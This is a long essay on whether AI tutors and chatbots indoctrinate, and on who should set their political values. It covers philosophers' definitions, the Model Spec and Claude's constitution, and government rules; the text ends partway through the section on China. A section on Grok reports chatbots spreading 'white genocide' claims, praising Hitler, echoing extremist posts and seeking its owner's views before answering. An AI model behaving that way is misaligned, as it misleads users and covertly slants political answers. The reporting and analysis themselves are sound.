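# AI and indoctrination: who decides the values AI systems promote in schools and public life

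## What counts as indoctrination, and how values get into an AI system

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about history, elections and public policy. Schools also use AI tutors, which are teaching products built on the same general models. The answers depend on choices made by the company or institute that trained the model (its developer), the firm that built the tutor, and sometimes a government or a teacher. Those choices may affect civic attitudes, meaning people's views about government, public policy, rights, parties and their duties as citizens. Some people fear that whoever sets a system's goals could shape these attitudes on a scale no teacher or broadcaster has had, and they call this indoctrination.

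People disagree about who should decide which values AI systems promote. Some would leave the decision to developers, under rules that the developers publish. Others would give it to elected governments, to families and individual users, or to teachers and independent regulators. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI systems change opinions at all and whether pupils are easier to influence than adults. Some of it is about what "indoctrination" means, because two people can agree about every detail of a lesson and still disagree about whether it indoctrinates.

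### Four tests and one lesson

Indoctrination is teaching that leaves people with beliefs that evidence and argument can no longer easily change. Philosophers of education have long disagreed about whether to define it this way, by its result, or by the content taught, the method or the teacher's intention. The word was once harmless. Raimondi's *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination* (2021) summarises a history according to which "indoctrination" and "education" named the same practice until the seventeenth century, and their meanings diverged as democratic ideas about schooling took hold.

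Suppose an AI tutor teaches a class of fourteen-year-olds about a strike. It accurately describes the strikers' wages, the injuries at the works and the police charge on the picket line, but leaves out the employer's offer of arbitration and the strikers' assaults on men who went on working. Nobody at the developer, the tutor company or the school wanted the class to side with the strikers, and the tutor could as easily have left out facts that helped the strikers' case. Researchers have run a similar experiment on AI-written history summaries.

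On the content test, a lesson indoctrinates because of what it teaches, usually an ideology or a doctrine. According to Raimondi, the philosopher Antony Flew counted teaching as indoctrination only if the doctrine was false or not known to be true. Gregory and Woods thought it made almost no sense to speak of indoctrinating a boy into the belief that Big Ben is in London. John White replied that teachers can fix beliefs in children's minds that are not doctrines at all, such as the belief that they are of limited intelligence. Each of the tutor's sentences about the strike easily passes the content test, so a fact-checker who judged them one by one would clear the tutor. The lesson as a whole may still fail. In *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines*, Dahlbeck (2021) takes from the philosopher David Copp a version of the test on which the objection is to partisan or biased teaching, and a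 one-sided selection of truths is both.

Under the method test, whether teaching counts as indoctrination depends on how it is done. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, describes the test's most promising form, in which a teacher indoctrinates by getting students to believe things without enabling them to evaluate those beliefs rationally. The strike lesson looks bad by this standard, since a pupil cannot weigh an offer of arbitration that she has never heard of. The damage is smaller if she asks a follow-up question and the tutor then gives the employer's case in full. But method is a poor guide on its own. Teachers drill the multiplication tables and parents teach hygiene without giving reasons, and few people would call either indoctrination. The test also misses real cases. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, point out that the most flagrant indoctrinators appeal to argument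 all the time and train their pupils in standard rebuttals of heresy, which an AI tutor would be very good at supplying.

I. A. Snook gives the best-known defence of the intention test. On Snook's definition, a person indoctrinates by teaching with the intention that pupils believe something "regardless of the evidence". The strike case seems to pass, because nobody set out to do that. But Raimondi explains that Snook counts as intended both what the teacher desires and what the teacher foresees as likely or inevitable. Snook excludes what was merely foreseeable, to spare naive teachers who indoctrinate by accident. Suppose the tutor company had run a trial before release, found that pupils clung to the strikers' side whatever they read afterwards, and released the product unchanged. It would have foreseen the result, so by Snook's standard it would be indoctrinating. The test is an awkward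 basis for policy because the company could have avoided that verdict by never running the trial.

Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, argues against the intention test with a similar example. A teacher who believes something strongly enough may be sure that all possible evidence supports it, and may sincerely present it as a matter of reasons and evidence. But that teacher also screens what the class considers and how, and the students end up closed to evidence that an outsider would count against the view. Burtt adds the opposite case of a would-be indoctrinator whose students see through the plan, so intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for indoctrination.

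The remaining test is the result of the teaching. Callan and Arena, in a passage that Dahlbeck quotes, say that people hold a belief close-mindedly when excessive emotional attachment to its truth leaves them unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons against it. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, also judges by consequences. He asks whether the teaching produces beliefs that pupils hold on some basis other than evidence and argument, "regardless of what the teacher intends". On this test, one has to look at the pupils to classify the strike lesson, because reading the lesson is not enough. If a pupil sides with the strikers but changes her mind after reading the employer's letters, she has had a bad history lesson but has not been indoctrinated. If the class dismisses the letters as bosses' lies without reading them, the tutor has indoctrinated the pupils, or helped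 to.

A standard objection, which Burtt takes from the philosopher Barbara Peterson, is that one can never be sure the teacher caused the closed mind, rather than the family, the town or the pupil's temperament. Burtt answers that intentions are just as hard to see, and that we should examine the habit of belief that a long course of teaching promotes. The objection seems weaker still with software, because researchers can give an AI tutor to some classes at random, withhold it from others, and compare the results. But they would need to measure more than a change of opinion. If readers of a slanted summary move towards the strikers, the summary has influenced them, but this is indoctrination only if they then respond less to good evidence on the other side. One-sided facts by themselves do not obviously create the emotional attachment that Callan and Arena have in mind.

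### Can a system indoctrinate?

All four tests were designed for a teacher facing a class, so they fit AI badly. Rebecca Taylor's *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) criticises earlier result-based accounts for focusing narrowly on the indoctrinator and the indoctrinated. Taylor proposes instead that indoctrination is a complex system of teaching in which people with authority help to produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. Dahlbeck identifies two necessary conditions in this account, a closed-minded outcome and an asymmetry of authority between those who teach and those who learn. The textbook author, the head teacher, the school board and the parents can each contribute a little to that outcome without any one of them causing it alone, and each bears part of the responsibility.

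The strike lesson meets the authority condition because the school chose the tutor and the pupil has to use it. Whether it meets the other condition depends on what else the pupil encounters. A class that also reads the employer's letters, argues with a sceptical teacher and hears a grandfather's story of crossing the picket line has plenty of chances to correct the lesson. If the textbook, the homework helper and the search engine all draw on the same model, the pupil may meet the same omission several times and take the repetition for confirmation. In a town with several history teachers, there is some chance that one teacher's slant will be challenged by another's. Taylor's account is the most useful of the group for AI because it takes these surroundings into account, and it doesn't require anyone to intend to indoctrinate. Ranalli (2025), in *The Philosophy of Indoctrination*, goes further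 and names technological systems among the sources of indoctrination, "whether by accident or by design".

White objected to Taylor's view that responsibility is shared. In the reply that Dahlbeck reports, White holds that the primary indoctrinators are the policymakers who run a system and take steps to stop people reflecting on it. A teacher inside such a system may be as much its victim as the students are. Applied to AI, this would shift the charge of indoctrination from the classroom to the developer, the tutor company or the ministry that bought the product. It would also make intention matter again, so the strike lesson would again not count as indoctrination. Taylor's view seems better suited to accidental indoctrination and White's to deliberate control, and there is no strong reason to expect only one of these from AI systems.

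Some philosophers would stop using the term "indoctrination" altogether. Sonia Maria Pavel, in the Blog of the APA's *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), argues that every definition catches too much, because children acquire the ability to reason through processes that are not themselves rational, such as learning a language, absorbing family habits and growing attached to particular people. On classroom walls, for example, a flag, a national motto and a poster welcoming everyone (a school in Idaho told a teacher to take one down) have all been called indoctrination, but leaving the wall bare is also a choice. Pavel thinks that looking at the wider system does not help, because calling a system indoctrinating requires first deciding which closed-minded attachments are worrying, and devotion to personal liberty is rarely counted among them. *Does indoctrination still matter?* (Hand,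 2025) responds to this general kind of scepticism by defending the usual view that indoctrination is a real and distinctive vice of teaching, and is neither impossible, unavoidable nor desirable.

Pavel seems right that no definition of indoctrination will settle what a school should put in a lesson about a strike. A definition is useful for a narrower purpose, separating complaints about what pupils believe from complaints about whether they can still change their minds. Somebody must also choose the content, and with an AI tutor it is often unclear who did.

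### Persuasion, settled facts and civic norms

Indoctrination and persuasion both aim at belief, but they work differently. On Gideon Yaffe's account of manipulation, which Raimondi adopts, an indoctrinator changes which facts a person counts as reasons and what they count as reasons for, and then keeps those changes in place. An honest persuader offers reasons without altering how the person responds to them. When a chatbot openly argues that the strikers were right, the user knows it is arguing and can look for the reply. A system that pushes users towards the same view without telling them removes that warning. Such covert steering is objectionable even where it falls short of indoctrination, because users have no chance to be on their guard, though they may still change their minds freely afterwards.

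A teacher does not indoctrinate by teaching settled matters as settled. Ranalli gives the example of pupils who learn that the Earth is round and never hear the flat-earth case; staging a debate would mislead them about the evidence. Many philosophers draw on a working rule called the epistemic criterion. As Warnick and Smith state it, a teacher may endorse the correct position where there is no legitimate controversy and should stay neutral where there is one. Hand, who proposed a version of the criterion in 2008, defends it again in *Revisited* (2025). Warnick and Smith object that learning to be rational has many sides, so the state of the controversy does not by itself determine how firmly to teach. They want room for a "soft-directive" style between endorsement and neutrality.

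Under this rule, the tutor would state the date of the strike, the wages and the number of injured as facts, and teach whether the strikers were justified as an open question. This is roughly what is called a duty of balance, a rule that disputed political questions be taught as disputed, with opposing views presented fairly. However, the rule does not determine which facts to include, which was the lesson's only problem, and someone still has to decide which questions are settled.

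Basic civic norms are the hardest of the three, because they are values and schools teach them on purpose. Hand defends teaching them by arguing that people are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, have limited sympathy for strangers, and live with moderately scarce resources. Any group living under those conditions tends towards conflict and failures of cooperation. Everyone therefore has good reason to accept some common standards, which forbid killing, stealing and cheating and require people to keep promises, treat others fairly and help those in need. Hand considers this argument sound, and concludes that a teacher can give it to children and cultivate the standards in them without indoctrinating anyone. The argument covers only a short list of norms, and would not justify a tutor in teaching that a particular strike law is just.

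Ranalli (2022), in *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination*, argues that people can be indoctrinated into liberal democratic beliefs just as they can into fascist ones. On this account, indoctrination teaches a belief together with the idea that seriously considering the alternatives is shameful or irrational. An AI tutor that explains why votes should count equally, and answers a pupil who doubts it, is giving civic education. If it treats the doubt as a sign of bad character, it has started to indoctrinate the pupil, even if the norm is true.

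### From training text to the classroom

The tutor's slant has a cause even if nobody intended it. At least seven sets of decisions, made by different people, shape what the pupil reads.

The earliest decisions that shape a model's values concern its training text. A model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and code. The developer decides what to collect, what to filter out and what to weight more heavily. Few of these decisions are about politics, but they have political effects. For example, a model's default account of a strike will tend to resemble whichever source produced most of the surviving writing about it, whether labour historians or the employer's newspapers. Developers' own staff can inspect the collection, but most commercial developers describe it publicly only in broad terms. Some research institutes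 release theirs in full.

The next stage is post-training, in which the model learns how to behave and which answers to prefer. Typically, human raters or other AI models following written guidance compare candidate answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) notes that the resulting values depend on the raters' preferences and on how the developer sets up the procedure. The developer chooses both the raters and the procedure. Outsiders seldom see the detailed guidance or the ratings, and mostly have to infer them from the model's behaviour.

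Autenrieth's own study is an example of such inference. A panel of 23 experts rated 48 principles for AI in education and agreed on 29 of them in the main round. Autenrieth turned the principles into 144 short scenarios and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose between every possible pair ten times, for a total of 102,960 choices. The choices were almost perfectly consistent. In 99.78% of the sampled triples, if the model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. Its choices matched the experts' views on most matters where the experts agreed, but they also favored one side on matters where the experts were split. For example, the model gave priority to emotional responsiveness, whereas in a later round only 5.9% of the experts wanted an AI simply to give emotional support itself. The rest wanted it to refer the learner to a human or thought the answer depended on context.

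The study has limits as evidence about classrooms. The model had to reply with "A" or "B", so it could not answer "it depends", and a forced choice between descriptions is quite different from a tutoring session. The method also cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of the training text. Still, the results make it hard to claim that a model has no leanings on questions where educators disagree.

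Published rules are the part of the process that anyone can read. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, including on political questions, and how far other companies may change that behaviour when they build on the model. Each developer writes its own rules and can change them. The rules state the developer's aims, so even if they promise even-handedness, the answers pupils get may not be even-handed.

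The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. Whoever makes the app writes the prompt, whether that is the model's developer or someone else building on the model. The instructions might be to keep answers short, avoid discussing living politicians, or take a certain tone about the national past. Some developers publish the prompts for their own apps, but pupils normally don't see them while using a product. The product's maker can change the prompt overnight without retraining the model.

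In *The Ethics Engine*, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) describe a tool that gives models psychologists' questionnaires, on authoritarianism for instance, while instructing them to answer as a progressive activist or a social conservative. They stress that a model's expressed values shift greatly with framing and instructions, though each model keeps a recognisable average tendency. Such role-play shows what a model can be told to express, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary tutor prompt, which would rarely assign a political character.

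The tutor company also chooses the underlying model, which it may later replace. It fits the product to a curriculum, blocks some topics for younger children, and writes the teaching instructions, such as to ask guiding questions before giving an answer. A rule against "upsetting content" could remove the police charge or the assaults on working men from the strike lesson, even if the company had no political motive. Schools see the contract and the company's description of the product, but they may not see the instructions unless they negotiate for them.

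Many tutors also search the web, a licensed library or the school's own materials before answering, and pass the passages they find to the model. Those passages depend on whoever chose the library and whoever designed the ranking, which may be a separate search company. This step is more visible than most because the product can show its citations. But a pupil who checks them sees only the documents the search returned, and would not see the employer's letters if they ranked twentieth.

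The teacher's settings come last, if the product offers them. They can include the topic, the reading level, uploaded documents and an instruction to present both sides. The teacher knows these settings and can often read the pupils' conversations afterwards, while parents usually see less. A teacher who notices that the arbitration offer is missing can put it back in a minute, which is the easiest correction anywhere in the process. But the teacher has to know about the strike already and have time to read the tutor's conversations with thirty pupils.

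The influences that affect the most people thus tend to be the hardest to inspect. The teacher's settings are the easiest to inspect and affect one class, while the training text and post-training guidance affect every product built on the model and are the hardest for outsiders to examine. Published rules are the exception because they are both public and far-reaching.

Around 2020, when automated tutors were far cruder, Chris Piech and Lisa Einstein warned in Scientific American's *A Vision of AI for Joyful Education* that expanding education through a centralised model reduces how many people decide what is taught. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI systems, and most of those systems are built on models from a handful of developers. Schools have adopted AI less evenly, but a plan El Salvador announced in December 2025 would give a single company's tutor to more than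 a million pupils.

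## The view that the developer should set the values, under published rules

The developers argue that somebody has to decide how a model answers a question about a strike or an election, and they think the company that trains the model is best placed to do so, provided that it publishes its rules. They are responding to the concern that leaving the choice of values to one company may be the worst option when its tutor reaches more than a million pupils.

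### The developers' case

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts by arguing that greater intelligence does not settle questions of value. A better model gets more maths problems right, but an instruction to "be helpful and safe" leaves open what to do when helpfulness and safety conflict, or when people disagree about what helps. A model with only that instruction would make the value judgments itself, and nobody could debate them. OpenAI would rather have people write the judgments down, so that users, researchers and policymakers can read and dispute them.

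One reason for the developer, rather than someone else, to write the rules is that it knows more about why its models depart from them. OpenAI gives several explanations for departures from its Model Spec. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then go wrong in a new situation. A parent or a ministry looking at a slanted history answer cannot tell which of these produced it, whereas the developer has the training records and can run experiments. OpenAI admits that putting the rules into practice is still partly an art, but it knows a good deal more than outsiders do.

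Another reason is that a developer can change a system prompt in minutes, while a school may keep using a faulty textbook for years and a legislature may take years to amend a law.

The developers argue that publishing the rules checks this power. Public rules let a user who gets a one-sided answer tell whether it is a bug, which the company should fix, or intended behavior, which the user can argue against. OpenAI adds that written rules constrain the company too, because it has to make any change explicit.

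The last argument is commercial. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which mostly describes the company's bias tests, argues that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people trust it to be objective. By this reasoning, a company that slanted its chatbot's answers would lose customers to its rivals.

The appeal to competition seems the weakest part of this view, at least for schools. Customers can only punish a slant they notice, some would pay for a slant they share, and a company that sells advertising also has to please advertisers. Pupils also don't choose their tutor. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says it gives wide latitude to firms building on its models because it trusts that those imposing overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive "in an open market". A fourteen-year-old whose school has signed a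 three-year contract is not in an open market. The school is in one when it signs, but the people who sign will rarely have read many of the tutor's conversations.

### What the two rulebooks say about politics

OpenAI's Model Spec calls the firms that build products on a model "developers", while Anthropic's constitution calls them "operators". Both terms cover the company behind the strike tutor.

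The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by the product maker's instructions, the user's, and finally guidelines, which the model may drop if the context suggests that it should. When two instructions conflict, the model follows the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the latest version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five underlying values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the red lines had not changed and the ranking was fundamentally the same, so the 2025 text is still a fair guide to both.

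The main rule on politics is that the model should approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists this among the stronger defaults that survived the revision. Users and product makers can get a particular perspective, but only if they ask explicitly, and the model should not guess at one from what the person seems to want to hear. In the strike lesson, a model free to guess might give a pupil whose earlier messages sounded sympathetic to unions a more sympathetic history than the pupil at the next desk, and neither would know. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most of the other rules are also defaults that users and product makers can change, with firm limits only where people need protecting.

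Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude to professionals who serve people of every political persuasion and mostly keep their politics to themselves. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and be able to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. This reticence applies to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so. That is close to the epistemic criterion Hand defends for teachers. Anthropic also trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

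| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed political questions | Approach them objectively | Give balanced information in neutral terms |
| The model's own opinions | Take a side only on explicit request | Keep opinions on hot-button issues private by default |
| Settled facts | Be truthful, unless someone explicitly asks for a different stance | State them plainly, even where some people will dislike them |
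| What a product maker may change | Most defaults, including the point of view | Most defaults, including those on politics |
| What a product maker may not change | Safety rules, including extra ones for users under 18 | Honesty towards users, and the bar on turning Claude against their basic interests |
| The company's promise about its own conduct | Never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT on purpose | To be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions |

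The two texts agree on the default and differ more on how a product maker can change it. Suppose the tutor company writes a system prompt telling the model to teach the strike from the strikers' point of view. Under the Model Spec, this explicit instruction outranks both the default of objectivity and a pupil's request for the employer's side. OpenAI has a red line against using its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", but a single partisan history lesson probably doesn't cross it. The promise about objectivity in the last row of the table applies to ChatGPT users. OpenAI encourages product makers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

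Under the constitution, the tutor company could also ask for one-sided material, which would be fine for a debating app. But the constitution counts selective emphasis as a way of deceiving someone, and a product maker cannot waive that standard. A pupil who thinks she is getting an ordinary history lesson would be deceived in this way, so Claude would have grounds to mention the arbitration offer, or at least to tell her that it is giving one side. In principle this protects pupils better, but it depends more on the model's judgment, because Claude has to work out what the pupil believes she is reading.

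Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for human readers and wants rules precise enough that two people would agree on whether an answer breaks them. Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude and warns that the text may read oddly to anyone else. The Model Spec is probably better for holding a company to account, because it is easier to catch a model breaking a rule than to show that it has failed to be even-handed in spirit, though the constitution may work better in cases that nobody foresaw.

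Neither text was written mainly with classrooms in mind. The closest either company comes is OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which added principles for users aged 13 to 17. These aim at safe, age-appropriate support, which is a different problem from preventing a lopsided account of a strike.

### Nobody elected these companies

The obvious objection is that no voter chose the people who write these documents. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) partly concedes the point, opening by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Both companies have tried to answer the objection by asking the public for its views.

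*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, describes an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region, and asked them what rules an AI should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", trained one model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

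About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The models trained on the two constitutions did equally well on tests of language and maths, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes that covers nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. The two models expressed similar political views.

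The experiment showed that ordinary people can write workable rules for a model. It was less useful for deciding political values because of how the researchers filtered the statements. The votes revealed two groups with different outlooks. One proposal was for the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another was for it to put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement to go into the public constitution. Seeking consensus is a reasonable way to write rules for everyone, but it removes the very questions on which people fear indoctrination, and somebody still has to decide how a model should talk about them.

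The results were not binding. The model trained on the public's rules was a research model, and Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public's. In 2024 it did add at least one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI later ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, then surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave and published the results in August 2025. It compared their views with its existing Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. This affected a real product more than Anthropic's experiment did. But a worldwide survey of that size reveals little about opinion in any one country, and schools argue about their own country's politics. OpenAI also decided which disagreements to act on. Any employee may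 propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company's departments give final approval.

Developers can also reply, without relying on surveys, that nobody elects newspaper editors, textbook publishers or search engine designers, and that most democracies prefer it that way. People can reasonably ask that such institutions be open about their standards and that the public be able to go elsewhere. OpenAI also argues that it limits its own power by letting users and product makers steer the model. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

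This is a fair answer for an adult who can choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It works less well for compulsory schooling, where textbooks usually have to satisfy an elected or publicly appointed body. It also gives more control over the AI to whoever ranks higher, and in a school the company providing the AI tutor ranks above the pupil.

### Who controls the company

Even people who accept that companies may set the values might worry about how few people run those companies. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing that month, two small groups hold nearly all the power at the company.

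The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board of directors, and its trustees may not directly own company shares. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their ordinary shares, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. People who buy shares on the stock market will have almost no say.

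None of these votes is about Claude's constitution, which is a company document and not part of Anthropic's corporate charter. It does not specify who must approve an amendment. In practice, the staff who write it answer to the company's executives, who answer to the board, and the trust chooses most of the board. The trustees could in principle replace directors who allowed the company to slant Claude's answers, but they would first have to find out, and then decide to use a drastic power over what might look like an editorial matter. Parents, schools and governments have no formal role in this chain.

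Defenders of the arrangement can say that it is meant to stop investors who want more revenue from forcing Anthropic to flatter its users or please a powerful customer. Those investors lack the votes to do so easily, and the trustees have no shares whose price they might wish to protect. This is a real advantage over an ordinary listed company. But it does not address the possibility that the founders and trustees share a political outlook and do not notice that Claude shares it too, which a more varied group of owners might complain about.

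### Rules that change overnight

The third objection is that a company can easily override its own rules. The standard example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok publicly answers questions from users who tag it on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things, such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

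xAI did publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, so the next episode is a small test of what publishing the rules achieves. In early July xAI added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The lines were public, and journalists read them. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The same day, xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness.

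On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said an update to other software that fed the bot had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. Among other things, these told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, it had echoed users' extremist posts. xAI said it had removed the old code and that the underlying language model was not at fault. If that account is right, the cause was not in the public prompt that people had been reading.

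A third problem appeared within days, after xAI released a new model, Grok 4. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and saw it search X for Musk's posts about the conflict before answering. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk might think. The company changed the prompt again, this time instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and published the change.

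Defenders of developer control can find some support in these episodes. xAI fixed each fault quickly, in one case within a day, and because the replies were public, users caught the faults almost at once. xAI also had nothing as detailed as the Model Spec at the time, so the episodes are better evidence about a company with thin rules than about published rules in general. But a tutor talks to one pupil at a time, so its replies don't get the same public scrutiny. If a history tutor were given a prompt like the one of 14 May, its odd remarks about South Africa would probably still reveal the change. A subtler change, which only dropped the employer's offer of arbitration from lessons on strikes, could go unnoticed for a whole school year.

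### What publication secures

Publishing the rules lets outsiders see when they change, at least when the company keeps its old versions online. OpenAI dates each version of the Model Spec and leaves superseded ones up. This allowed Mowshowitz to report, five days after the October revision, that OpenAI had moved the duty to control side effects from the root level to the user level and had removed passages about loving humanity and being curious. The political parts have changed as well. The first Model Spec, in May 2024, had a rule that the model should not try to change anyone's mind. In its example, a user who insisted that the Earth was flat got one correction and then an assurance that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI dropped that rule in the 2025 versions.

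Smaller changes come to light in the same way. In a January 2025 policy paper on the American AI industry, OpenAI wrote that models should be "politically unbiased by default". It then issued a new draft without the phrase. Because both drafts were public, people could ask why. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), the company said it was streamlining the document and still had the commitment elsewhere, which may well be true.

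Publishing the rules also lets outsiders test whether the model follows them. Alongside its March 2026 essay, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. Anyone who doubts that the model is objective can write harder scenarios and publish the results.

Publishing rules cannot make a model follow them, as both companies admit. Grok 4's search for Musk's opinions shows that a model can develop a political behavior that appears in none of its instructions.

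The published text is also incomplete. OpenAI says that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, and that the public version may leave out details. Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidelines on particular subjects and wants it to put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution. Readers must trust that the unpublished guidance agrees with the published text. An AI tutor also receives instructions from the product maker, and neither developer requires the product maker to publish them.

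Finally, nobody outside the company can enforce the rules. A consumer-protection agency might hold the company to a plain promise, such as OpenAI's pledge about system messages in ChatGPT. But most of the other rules describe aims, and it is hard to prove that a company has broken an aim. A school could get a firmer commitment by copying the relevant clauses into its contract with the tutor company, along with a right to see the system prompt and be told of any change to it. The clauses would then bind the tutor company, but the school would be helping to set the rules.

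## The view that elected governments should set the values

A school district that writes a developer's political rules into its contract is already using public authority over what an AI tutor teaches. Supporters of government control would go further and have the legislature or the education ministry set those rules for every school. Most democracies already treat the rest of the curriculum this way. In England, citizenship has been compulsory for pupils aged 11 to 16 since 2002, and ministers set its content. In Texas, an elected board of fifteen votes on the social studies standards. A tutor that explains a strike to fourteen-year-olds does much the same job as a textbook, so it seems odd to let a company in San Francisco decide what the tutor says when a public board decides what the textbook must cover.

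Voters can also remove elected officials who make bad decisions, which they can't do with the staff who write OpenAI's Model Spec. In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, required biology classes to hear a statement presenting "intelligent design" as an alternative to evolution. In November 2005 voters voted out all eight board members standing for re-election, and six weeks later a federal judge ruled the policy unconstitutional.

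Supporters can add that all citizens have a stake in how schools teach politics, because they will live under the governments that today's pupils later elect. A government can also compel a company to hand over a system prompt or submit to an inspection, while a parent can only ask.

Elections are a crude check, though. People choose a government for its record on taxes, hospitals and crime, and hardly anyone will change their vote over the instructions given to an AI tutor. The pupils cannot vote. The argument is also circular, because a government that used the tutor to win pupils over would later face voters whose views it had helped to shape, which would weaken the check when it was most needed.

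### Gutmann's two limits on majorities

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the American political philosopher Amy Gutmann asks who should have authority over the education of future citizens. She rejects giving all of it to the state, to parents, or to experts who would keep children's options as open as possible. People in a free society disagree about what a good life is, and each of these arrangements would let one party impose its answer. Gutmann argues that citizens, parents and professional educators should share the authority and settle their disagreements through democratic politics, even when the majority chooses badly.

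Gutmann sets two limits on the majority's power. Under the principle of nonrepression, neither the state nor any group within it may use education to restrict rational deliberation about competing ideas of the good life and the good society. Under the principle of nondiscrimination, no educable child may be denied an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics. She derives both from democracy itself, because the next generation would not be governing itself if a majority could stop it from thinking about the alternatives or could educate only some children to take part.

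Nonrepression does not require neutrality, so schools may teach honesty, toleration and mutual respect, since deliberation depends on them. A ministry could therefore tell an AI tutor to defend equal voting rights and explain the country's strike law, but not to change the subject when a pupil asks what the law's critics think. The ministry would breach nondiscrimination if it gave academic schools a tutor that debates the strike with pupils and gave vocational schools one that only drills them on vocabulary.

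So Gutmann supports elected governments only within limits, and the argument does not support governments that voters cannot remove. Voters must also be able to remove a government in practice, which requires an opposition that can campaign and reporters who can find out what the tutor tells children. Three governments have already set rules for the values in AI systems, and they differ widely in how well they meet this standard.

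### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Education. The Measures require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that runs from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. They also ban output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Measures exempt systems that an organisation develops or uses without offering them to the public.

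In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a document that set numerical tests for AI models, giving engineers a way to measure compliance with vague requirements such as upholding "core socialist values". Developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, with violations of core socialist values listed first, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers should pass. They also need at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it should refuse 95% of them. Another set of at least 500 covers subjects that the model ought to discuss, such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these questions. A national standard based on the document took effect on 1 November 2025.

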